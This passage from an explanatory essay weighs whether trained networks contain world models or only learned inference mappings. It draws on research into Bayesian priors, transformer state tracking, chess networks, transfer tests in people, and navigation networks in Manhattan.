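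Even so, there is some evidence against a table. Mikulik and colleagues trained the networks on 20-step episodes, and in their examples the networks still matched the optimal agents over 30 steps. A table of the training histories would have had no entries for the last ten steps.

### Must the prior be anywhere?

Suppose every possible bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

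$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

One agent could count from zero and use this formula for its output, so the prior is in the added 1 and 2. Another could start with counts of 1 and 1 and output the share of heads, so the prior is in its starting state. A third could look up the answer in a table. For up to twenty flips, the table needs 231 entries, one for each possible combination of the number of heads and the number of tails. All three agents make the same predictions.

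If the coins come from a mint that usually makes them nearly fair, the correct formula becomes $(h+5)/(h+t+10)$. The first agent needs two new numbers in its formula, and the second needs new starting counts. The third needs 220 new entries, since only the 11 with equal numbers of heads and tails stay the same.

A network that gives the Bayesian answers therefore doesn't have to hold the prior as a separate component. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the related point that optimal Bayesian behaviour in a trained network is the implicit solution to an optimization problem rather than an explicit modelling assumption.

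The answers may still contain information about the prior. Multiplying the coin agent's predictions for two successive heads gives $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$ under the first prior and $1/2 \times 6/11 = 3/11$ under the second, so one can tell the two priors apart from the predictions alone. The network in the dog example reveals less, because many priors are compatible with its two answers. Neither system's behaviour shows where the prior is, or whether anyone could change it without changing everything else. The standard way to change the prior of a prior-data fitted network is to retrain it on samples from the new prior.

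## Can a network's size and depth rule out one reading?

In the coin example, a table of 231 entries covered every sequence of up to twenty flips, because only the numbers of heads and tails mattered. If every history needs its own entry, the table quickly becomes too large for any network as the histories get longer. Simulating a process one step at a time takes little storage, but each step depends on the one before, so a long simulation needs many layers. A network might therefore be too small for the table or too shallow for the simulation, and we could then rule out that option without looking inside the network.

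### Counting units and layers

The night watchman's network had four units for three hours of card swipes, one for each record that leaves him inside. Half of the $2^T$ possible records for $T$ hours leave him inside, so a network that lists them needs $2^{T-1}$ units. That is 524,288 units for 20 hours and about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 100 hours. A network that simulates him only has to store his current location and the rule that a swipe changes it. But if each layer handles one hour, it needs 100 layers for 100 hours.

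A network with 12 layers and 100 million weights is too small for this list and too shallow for this simulation, but it could combine the two. Ten of its layers could each handle ten hours, using a list of the 1,024 possible ten-hour records to look up whether his location changed. The ten lists together would have only 10,240 entries.

There is also a much cheaper method, because the watchman is inside whenever the total number of swipes is odd. If $s$ is the total, a single hidden layer with one unit per hour can compute

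$$y = \max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2) - 2\max(0, s-3) + \dots$$

which is 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even. For 100 hours this takes 100 units, and the network never works out where he was at any earlier time.

Ruling out a list of cases doesn't rule out the inference reading, because a learned mapping can be far more compact than a list. It can even be smaller than the generative model, as in the barking dog example, where the recognition network has two weights and the generative model has three probabilities. Ruling out an hour-by-hour simulation doesn't rule out the model reading either, if a network can apply a rule for change without going through every state.

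### Skipping the intermediate states

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) examine how networks can do this for finite-state machines, such as the watchman's two locations and the rule connecting them. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. To exclude lists, they also look for shortcuts whose width stays reasonable.

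Their general method is to represent what a series of inputs would do to any state, instead of representing the state itself. Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row. The move L swaps the left two cups and R swaps the right two. Starting from ABC, L gives BAC and R then gives BCA. Whatever the order of the cups, L followed by R moves the first cup to the end. For the sequence LRLRLRLR, one layer can combine the moves into four such pairs, the next can combine the pairs into two groups of four moves, and a third can combine those groups to find that all eight moves together also move the first cup to the end. The network may also work out the arrangement after move seven, but it doesn't use that arrangement to find the one after move eight.

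Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite-state machine this way, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. For many machines, including the watchman's, a fixed depth is enough for any length. A fixed depth is not enough to track shuffles of five objects, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

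Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how many layers a standard transformer would need to track a finite-state machine. With 32 layers, it can do so over sequences of up to 107 inputs, and with 80 layers, over about 440,000, so every four extra layers roughly double the length. Large language models are therefore seldom too shallow for this method, even when the steps to track far outnumber their layers.

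To see whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 machines. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs got over 99% of the states right on new sequences. The networks couldn't have memorized the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

The networks did much worse on unusual inputs. On the watchman's problem, accuracy fell when the share of ones in the sequence differed from the one half typical of training. Liu and colleagues think the networks counted the ones and then made mistakes on counts that training had rarely covered. The formula above has this weakness. With 100 units, it gives −1 for 101 swipes when the right answer is 1. Since a random record of 100 hours almost never contains more than 75 swipes, training would hardly adjust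 the units for higher counts.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position labels during training helped but didn't solve the problem. Recurrent networks had perfect accuracy in both tests. The number of swipes isn't part of the watchman's state, so an observer who knew only the rule and the watchman's location would have no reason to expect mistakes after many swipes.

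### One task, two algorithms

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are about $10^{208}$ possible sequences of 100 shuffles. The researchers generated only a million, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers for every possible sequence. Their main model had 12 layers, too few to handle the 100 shuffles one per layer.

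They then looked inside the models for signs of several algorithms. If a model went through the shuffles one by one, the longest sequence for which a probe could read the correct arrangement would grow by one shuffle with each layer. If it combined them in groups, that length would double with each layer. The probes' accuracy rose roughly exponentially through the layers, which fits combining in groups. The researchers also ran a model on an altered sequence and restored some of its activations from the original one. Those results fit combining in groups too.

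But some models first ruled out half of the possible arrangements. Every shuffle amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and adding these up shows which half is possible. The models did this in their early layers, using attention heads that put almost all their weight on the odd shuffles, and found the rest of the answer by combining shuffles. As sequences got longer than those in training, these models still got the correct half for a while after their complete answers had started to fail. Models that only combined shuffles generally did better on longer sequences.

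A model's size and depth could rule out a list and a step-by-step simulation, but couldn't show which of the two remaining algorithms it used. Two models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms, and the number of parameters had little effect on which one they learned. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that the traces they found are necessary but not sufficient for these algorithms, and they don't settle whether models track situations described in ordinary language in the same way.

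Both algorithms seem closer to the model reading than a list would be, because the activations represent what the shuffles do. But the test proposed for the watchman, which overwrites one state and checks whether the next one changes, could miss this, because overwriting the arrangement after move seven might not change the arrangement after move eight. A network like the one trained on Othello could also fail the test and still have learned something about how moves change the board.

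### A page of rules and a very large network

Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, point out that Go has only a few simple rules, but playing it at champion level takes a very large neural network. Most of the network's parameters must therefore serve inference, which here means getting from a position to a good move. They think a world model should be compact, whereas a network that does inference gets better as it gets larger. They argue that in current language models a single network has to be both, and they propose two separate components that learn at the same time.

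The large network is necessary only if the answer has to come quickly. A short program with the rules of Go could find the best move by searching, if it had practically unlimited time. The network's size also can't show whether it contains the rules, because a page of rules would add too little to notice. Few subjects can be worked out from a page of rules as Go can. A language model may need many parameters just to store the locations of the world's cities, for example.

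### Storing the results of a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of Stockfish, a very strong chess program that searches many moves ahead. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine over 24 years to compute. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict these estimates. It chooses a move by predicting the estimate for every legal move and playing the one with the highest.

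A separate program supplies the network with the legal moves. Without that help, a network of this type ranked a legal move first in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, because its training had never included illegal moves. A similar network trained to directly predict Stockfish's best move chose a legal move 99.5% of the time. The networks could therefore learn which moves are legal, but one that only had to rank legal moves didn't need to.

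The largest network is too small to hold even its training data as a plain list. Each estimate is one of 128 levels, or 7 bits, so listing them all would take about 107 billion bits. At 32 bits each, the network's parameters take up fewer than 9 billion. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data. In fast games on the website Lichess, it achieved a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates.

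Some of its weaknesses arise because it evaluates moves without forming a plan. When several moves seem certain to win, it may switch between ways of winning and never finish the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move in such positions. It also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs exploit. It can't detect that a position has occurred before, which can lead to a draw, because it is given only the current position.

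The smallest network, with 9 million parameters, also played Fischer random chess, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order but move as usual. Its rating against other programs was 1539, down from 2054 in standard chess. We would expect this drop if the network had learned conclusions that are most accurate for familiar positions. But the largest network's rating might have fallen less, and ratings in the two versions of the game may not be fully comparable.

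Depth mattered too. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with two layers solved 54.7% of a smaller set of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81.3%, but 32 layers were no better. Ruoss and colleagues note that extra layers could let a network carry out more steps of a search. But extra layers could also improve a direct mapping from positions to estimates, so we can't tell from depth alone whether the network looks ahead.

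### Why a hardness proof doesn't settle it

*The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) comes closest to a general proof that a network of reasonable size can't store all the conclusions that follow from a world model. A belief network is a generative model drawn as a diagram, with arrows to each variable from those it directly depends on. Cooper proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, then any method that does exact inference in every belief network must sometimes take computing time that grows faster than any power of the belief network's size.

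This result is about the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* stresses that it applies when the belief network is unrestricted, and that inference is much faster for some kinds of network. The bakery is one of the easy cases. Over thirty days, there are more than a billion possible sequences of bakers, but the customer can update the belief with a few multiplications a day because today's baker depends only on yesterday's.

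Typical cases may be easy even when the worst ones aren't, and a network can give approximate answers to the hard ones. The proof also isn't evidence for one reading over the other, because a network with a separate world model would still have to do inference with it, and exact inference would be just as hard.

### Which combinations exclude a reading?

The table shows what one can conclude about a network from its resources and accuracy. The second row assumes that each layer is too narrow to handle many steps.

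| The network | What this excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough to list every case it is tested on | Nothing | Both readings |
| Answers in a single pass with far fewer layers than steps | Going through the states one by one | Combining steps, or another compact mapping |
| Too small for a list, but accurate on new cases | A list of cases | A compact mapping, or a world model |
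| Small and recurrent, and accurate at every length | A list, or a shortcut that works only up to some length | An update rule, perhaps merged with how the network uses evidence |

The last row comes closest to ruling out a reading. A recurrent network carries forward only its current state, so if its predictions are always right, two histories that lead to different predictions must leave it in different states. Its updates must also follow the process's transition rule. But that rule may not be a separate component. For example, the matrices for updating beliefs about the bakers combine the chance that the baker changes with the chance that the bread burns.

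Researchers can test only finitely many lengths, but the results can still be informative. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), networks with recurrent parts generalized fully to longer sequences on three of four difficulty levels. Transformers didn't generalize fully even on the easiest level, where each variable gets a value once and keeps it.

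### Writing out the steps

The depth argument is based on the number of layers in a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning goes through all its layers again for each token, and can use what it has already written. A model with 12 layers that writes 100 tokens can therefore perform up to 1,200 layers of computation in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer can track any finite-state machine by using the written tokens as a kind of recurrent state, if the number of tokens is proportional to the length of the input.

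*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. A network can also take extra steps without writing them as text, by running some of its layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this method with written reasoning.

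Liu and colleagues found that training transformers to write down intermediate states, and to pay more attention to recent ones, removed the failures on unusual and longer sequences. But a model with more steps available may not use them well. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models tested in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* did well when variables simply received new values. When the new values depended on old ones, accuracy fell as the sequences got longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems.

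Writing out intermediate steps also weakens the storage argument. A model that writes down the arrangement of five objects after every shuffle can work from a table of the next arrangement for each pair of arrangement and shuffle, instead of a list of the $10^{208}$ possible sequences. The table has 14,400 entries, which a network could easily store, and it would contain the entire transition rule.

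## What happens when one part of the world is changed?

Suppose one of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects began to move them differently. In a table that gives the next arrangement for each combination of current arrangement and shuffle, 120 of the 14,400 entries would need changing. A network that had stored only the final arrangement for each sequence of 100 shuffles would have to relearn more than half of its answers, because each shuffle occurs in more than half of the sequences.

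In a transfer test, a researcher changes one component of a task, such as a prior, a rule or a goal, and checks whether the system can combine the new component with everything else it has learned, without retraining. This is the most direct way to tell whether a system has a world model or has only learned to infer, because a system that stores the components separately can replace one immediately, while a system that stores only conclusions has to relearn them.

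### Choosing the change

The change has to make the candidates give different answers. Models A and B are two of the generative models that give the same outputs as the network, 0.8 when $x=1$ and 0.2 when $x=0$. Model A has a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, and model B has a prior of 0.32 and likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.059. The table shows the probability of the hidden cause after $x=1$ and after $x=0$ if the prior changes but the likelihoods don't.

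| | Original prior | New prior of 0.5 | New prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Model B | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.89 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.06 |
| Unrevised mapping | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 |

If a researcher tells the network that the prior is 0.5 and its outputs stay at 0.8 and 0.2, the network isn't using model B. It could be using model A, whose prior was already 0.5, or a fixed mapping that ignores the stated prior. A stated prior of 0.1 would distinguish all three, because the mapping's outputs would stay the same while models A and B would give new outputs that differ from each other.

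A system can pass this test without having a complete model. By Bayes's rule, the odds of the cause after an observation equal the prior odds times a factor that depends only on the likelihoods. To switch to a new prior, it is therefore enough to calculate

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

In model B, the odds after $x=1$ are 4 and the prior odds are about 0.47. Changing the prior to 0.5 makes the prior odds 1, so the odds after $x=1$ become 4/0.47, or about 8.5, which is a probability of 0.89. This calculation uses the old conclusions and the old prior, but not the likelihoods. The old conclusions and prior determine the likelihoods only when $x$ has just two values. Testing whether a system also has separate likelihoods requires changing the likelihoods too.

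### Do people recombine what they have learned?

Psychologists met this problem when studying perception, because people often combine evidence almost as well as Bayes's rule allows. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argued that near-optimal performance is a weak test of whether someone is doing Bayesian inference. They showed that a process that barely resembles it can perform almost as well, and proposed testing for transfer instead.

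*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative process that learns from feedback, building a separate look-up table for each pairing of a prior with a kind of evidence. With enough practice, this process weights the prior and the evidence correctly, but it needs more practice for every new pairing. The brain might well work in a similar way. *Neural substrates of cognitive biases during probabilistic inference* describes a model of the brain that learns associations between cues and outcomes, and these associations already mix the prior and the likelihood.

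Kiryakova and her co-authors had 26 people look for a hidden octopus on a screen. Octopuses of one colour were always close to a certain spot, while those of the other colour were more spread out around a different spot. Eight dots scattered around the octopus gave a rough indication of where it was. If $\sigma_p$ is the spread of the octopuses and $\sigma_d$ the spread of the dots, an ideal observer gives the average position of the dots a weight of

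$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_d^2/8}$$

and gives the remaining weight to the usual spot. For the more spread-out octopuses, $w$ is 0.85 with dots of medium spread and 0.58 with widely scattered ones.

Participants practised with dots of small and medium spread for three blocks of 300 trials, then saw widely scattered dots for the first time. They relied on these about as much as on dots of medium spread, so there was no clear sign of transfer. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that dots of one colour were more spread out than dots of the other. These participants relied less on the widely scattered dots, though still far more than they should have. In a third experiment, people practised with all three spreads from the start and still relied on the dots too much, so part of the error had nothing to do with transfer.

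Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, developed a score that separates the two problems. Participants had to find a coin in a pond from the splashes around it. The score is the change in how much each person relied on the splashes when they came in a new pairing with a prior, divided by the change that Bayes's rule predicts from that person's own estimates of the prior and the evidence. A score of 1 means full transfer, and 0 means none. The average was 0.59 for people who had learned two priors one after the other and 0.46 for people who had learned them together, a difference that could be due to chance. So people did recombine what they had learned, but made only about half the adjustment that Bayes's rule predicts. In another experiment, they coped better with a new spread of splashes if it was between two familiar spreads than if it was outside them.

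### Changing the rewards or the routes

A system can also pass a transfer test for one component and fail it for another. Suppose room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains a prize of 10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains a prize of 1. Somebody choosing where to start could remember only the value of each starting room, or remember every door and prize and work out the values from them.

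The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, lies between these options. For each state, it stores how often every other state can be expected to follow, with later visits counting for less. Let $r$ be the list of rewards, $T$ the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, and $\gamma$ the discount for each step of delay. The values of the states are then

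$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\, r = M r$$

where $M$ is the successor representation. *Reward Bases* points out that an agent with $M$ in storage can recalculate every value immediately when the rewards change. But $M$ has the transitions worked into it, so changing one transition can make many of its entries wrong.

Now suppose the person explores again, starting only from rooms 3 and 4. Either the prizes in rooms 5 and 6 have swapped, or the doors have, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. In both cases, room 2 is now the better place to start.

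| What the system has stored | Choice after the prizes swap | Choice after the doors swap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each starting room | Room 1 (wrong) | Room 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation and prizes | Room 2 (right) | Room 1 (wrong) |
| Every door and every prize | Room 2 (right) | Room 2 (right) |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* says that researchers had traditionally taken success after either change as a sign of planning with a model. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared the two changes in 58 people, using sequences of pictures instead of rooms. People adjusted their preferences more when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had. They still adjusted somewhat to new transitions, and took longer to answer then. A mixture of the last two rows of the table predicts this pattern,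 but no single row does.

A person who planned with a full model but learned transitions more slowly than rewards could show the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a learner. To address this, Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment with a third kind of change, in which a large new reward altered the best choice halfway along a route. The transitions stayed the same, but the stored predictions about where the route would end were out of date. People adjusted to this about as poorly as to new transitions, which slow learning of transitions can't explain.

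The successor representation falls between the two readings. It represents where each state leads, which is more than a list of values, but it stores the results of applying the transition rule many times rather than the rule itself. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes how artificial agents with successor features, a generalization of the successor representation, can immediately evaluate old policies for a new reward if the reward is a weighted sum of features they already represent. Such an agent would pass a test with new rewards of this kind, but the test wouldn't show whether it could cope with a new transition.

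### Traces of earlier questions

Another test is to leave the world unchanged and vary the questions. If a system has a separate model and does inference afresh each time, its answers shouldn't depend on earlier questions.

People's answers do depend on this, as the experiment with the bribed officers suggested. In one experiment in Dasgupta's *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), participants learned that a photo contained, for example, a lamp, and estimated the probability that it also contained something beginning with W. Mentioning unlikely examples, such as a windmill, lowered their estimates. They then estimated the probability of an object beginning with W or F, without any examples. Answers to such follow-up questions averaged 46% if the first question had included unlikely examples and 57% if it had included none. A further experiment found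 the effect only when the two questions were related, so people weren't just repeating a similar number.

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) argue in *A theory of learning to infer* that the brain has a recognition model, which becomes most accurate on the questions that come up most often. To test this, they showed 201 people a wheel of fortune that selected one of two urns. The participants then saw a ball drawn from that urn and had to judge which urn it was. One group practised with lopsided wheels and nearly identical urns, so the wheel was usually the better clue. The other group practised with nearly even wheels and very different urns. Both groups then took the same test.

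The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each clue by fitting

$$\log \text{posterior odds} = \alpha_P \log \text{prior odds} + \alpha_L \log \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where Bayes's rule requires both weights to be 1. They also trained recognition networks on the same trials as the participants.

| Better clue in practice | People: wheel ($\alpha_P$) / ball ($\alpha_L$) | Networks: wheel ($\alpha_P$) / ball ($\alpha_L$) |
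|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.21 |
| Ball | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.71 |

All the information the participants needed was on the screen, so practice must have changed how they used it. The effect was much larger in the networks, which suggests that people didn't rely entirely on a learned mapping.

In an extreme case, a recognition network can ignore a component altogether. Suppose 15% of a city's cabs are green and the rest are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41%, but it would be 96% if 85% of the city's cabs were green. Dasgupta simulated recognition networks that received the share of green cabs as an input but were trained with only one share. Their answers didn't change when the share did. Networks trained on both shares responded, but too weakly. A network can therefore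 give answers that reflect the right prior, and receive that prior as an input, but still be unable to use a new one.

### Testing networks

Researchers can also use these designs on artificial networks, whose training they control. To test for Bayesian transfer, they could train a network on one prior with two kinds of evidence and on a second prior with only one kind, then test it on the second prior with the other kind. A score like Lin and colleagues' also requires the network's own estimate of each prior, which researchers could get from its answers when it has no evidence. For the test with rooms, they could give an agent new experience only from the middle of each route, then have it choose between the routes at the start. To look for traces of earlier questions, they could train two copies of a network on the same world with different mixes of questions and compare their answers on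 the same test.

High scores on ordinary problems can't replace tests that change one part of the world. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a small language model that can only solve chess puzzles. It beat recent open chess-trained language models on beginner-level puzzles, so a model can do well on these puzzles without a general understanding of the game.

A simple test would be to tell a language model in the prompt that bishops now move exactly two squares diagonally, and then ask for the legal moves in a position. The model would have to combine the new rule with the old ones, for example to tell whether a bishop now gives check. If it had learned only what bishops usually do, it would still have them slide across the board. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses invented rules of this kind, but language models must discover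 them from examples, and GPT-4o judges whether the rule they state is correct. In Wu's terms, this tests whether a model can acquire a rule rather than use one.

The Othello variants that Chawla and colleagues designed would also be useful here. The variant in which only the outermost trapped discs flip has the same starting board and legal-move rule as ordinary Othello, so only the update rule is new. The variant in which trapped discs disappear changes all three, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. After training a network on this second variant and ordinary Othello, researchers could test it on a hybrid in which players must trap discs, as in ordinary Othello, but the trapped discs disappear. A network with a complete list for each game and a switch between them would apply the wrong rule for either legal moves or updates. However, the network would have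 to learn about the hybrid from the hybrid's moves or from an edit to the network's activations, so it might fail only because it hadn't detected the change.

There is some evidence that language models form something like a successor representation from a prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave Llama a random walk through a network of linked states, broke down its activations into simpler features, and compared these with two learners, one that learned the successor representation and one that learned only the transition matrix. The highest correlation was 0.62 with the first and 0.49 with the second. This is only weak evidence, because the two representations overlap ($T$ is one of the terms of $M$) and a correlation doesn't show which one Llama uses. Researchers could test this by telling Llama that a distant link has changed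 and checking whether its predictions from the starting state change correctly.

The results of such tests can depend on how the researcher makes the change. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) compared four ways of changing the rewards in the input to networks that predict people's choices: replacing them with another participant's rewards, setting them all to 50, inserting a blank placeholder, and deleting them. The size of the effect depended on both the method and the network. Even the known process that had generated the choices gave effects of different sizes under two valid changes. A network's response is therefore hard to interpret by itself and is better compared with a known model's response to exactly the same change.

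### What if the network has practised the changes?

The main objection to the transfer test is that a network trained on many variants of a task may learn the transfer itself as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Dasgupta's recognition networks gave too little weight to the prior when they had two hidden units, but with eight this mostly disappeared and their posteriors were almost exactly right. The networks received the prior as an input and had trained on many different priors, so a change of prior was the kind of input they had been trained to handle.

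Something similar is possible in the two-outcome example. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the prior odds, and let a one-layer network output

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell - 1.39 + 2.77x)}}$$

This gives the same answers as model A for every prior, including 0.31 after $x=1$ when the prior is 0.1. The network would pass any test that changed only the prior. But if the hidden cause produced $x=1$ 40% of the time instead of 80%, both the −1.39 and the 2.77 would be wrong. The prior is therefore a separate component, while the likelihoods are merged into a mapping. The network's responses to new priors are the same whether we say that training has amortized the transfer or that the network has a replaceable prior.

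The test is more informative when training has left out most of the combinations. Suppose a task has ten possible priors, ten rules and ten goals, which makes 1,000 combinations. A researcher can show a network every prior, rule and goal using only 28 of these, by starting from one combination and changing one component at a time. If the network then gets the other 972 right, it can't have learned each combination separately. Getting them right would show very little if it had trained on all 1,000. The result could still be called a learned mapping, but the mapping would handle the three components independently, which is much of what people mean when they say a network has a world model.

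The same objection applies to people. Lin and colleagues note that earlier studies found successful transfer when participants had known the kind of evidence all their lives or had met it during training. People may have had years of practice at combining familiar evidence with new expectations. Learned transfer could also explain why they had more difficulty with splashes outside the familiar range, although someone with separate components could make the same mistakes by misjudging how reliable those splashes were.

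It is often unclear what a language model's training data left out, since people have written about many variants of chess, for example. Inventing new rules helps, but an invented rule may still resemble an existing one. A failure is easier to interpret if the researcher first confirms that the model can state the new rule and can answer the same questions under the old ones. The failure is then evidence that the model can't combine the new rule with its other knowledge. The model may still have a separate rule that it can't replace, like Wu's system, which kept its old map.

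## What do fine-tuning and detours reveal about learned rules?

A network trained only on taxi routes takes in only an origin, a destination and a series of turns, so researchers can't tell it that a street has closed. They can still force it off its route, or train it briefly on a new task and see how it generalizes. Vafa and colleagues forced detours on networks that gave directions in Manhattan, and later briefly retrained networks that predicted orbits and Othello moves. In both cases, networks with nearly perfect predictions did badly on these tests.

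### Same state, same continuations

Suppose a counter stands on a row of five squares. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, and it can't leave the row. All three moves are legal from squares 2, 3 and 4, so only longer sequences of moves can distinguish these squares. "Left, left" is legal from square 3 but not from square 2, and "right, right" is legal from square 3 but not from square 4.

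The Myhill–Nerode theorem extends this to any process that a finite-state machine can describe. In the smallest such machine, two histories lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. This is the same idea as the minimal predictive states of Shalizi and Crutchfield, with legality in place of probability.

Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to show why legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. In a variant of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the program's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

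They therefore proposed two metrics based on longer continuations. Both count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

- *Compression* uses two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers generate 30 continuations after one history and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. A single rejection counts as a failure.
- *Distinction* uses two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the states.

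### Directions in Manhattan

The map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and his co-authors trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after randomly changing each street's length to imitate traffic, and random walks. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

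| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both metrics. A probe could usually recover the taxi's location, even from networks that hardly ever accepted the same continuations after two routes to the same place.

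The researchers also reconstructed a map from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, using an algorithm that added a non-existent street only when a route required one. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. The researchers then inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

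The detours replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. With 1% of turns replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. That network's training routes contained no wrong turns, but a person with a street map could have found a new route. The random-walk network still gave valid routes 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced, and 74% of the time with three quarters replaced. That 74% fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

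Language models had similar problems with logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

*World Modeling in Transformers* disputes that the random-walk network has an incoherent map. The researchers found an activation pattern for each intersection and could recognize 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would be correct from that intersection, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

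They also ran a test close to the one proposed for the night watchman, overwriting one state and checking the next. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a turn as input, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. Erasing the network's record of earlier positions made its current position harder to read, while erasing its record of earlier turns did not. So this transformer seems to update its position from previous positions, which nobody has shown for the board in Othello. Its transition rule is largely a list of streets, as any map of Manhattan is.

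The mistakes arise because the patterns for different intersections overlap. The network stores more than 4,500 of them mostly within 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network outputs a turn that is legal at that other intersection. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and had at least 20 left before its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary routes, but 5.4% in the routes used for the map.

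The network represented the correct intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes to the intersection, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures therefore came from mistakes later in the journey. This explanation fits an earlier result of Vafa and colleagues, in which the random-walk network's compression score was 100% when they checked only the next turn.

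The test is also strict, because thirty continuations of 20 turns contain 600 predictions. If each prediction had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a rejection, the network would pass only about 55% of the time. But the score depended little on the number of continuations, so the rejections probably occur mostly on certain difficult routes.

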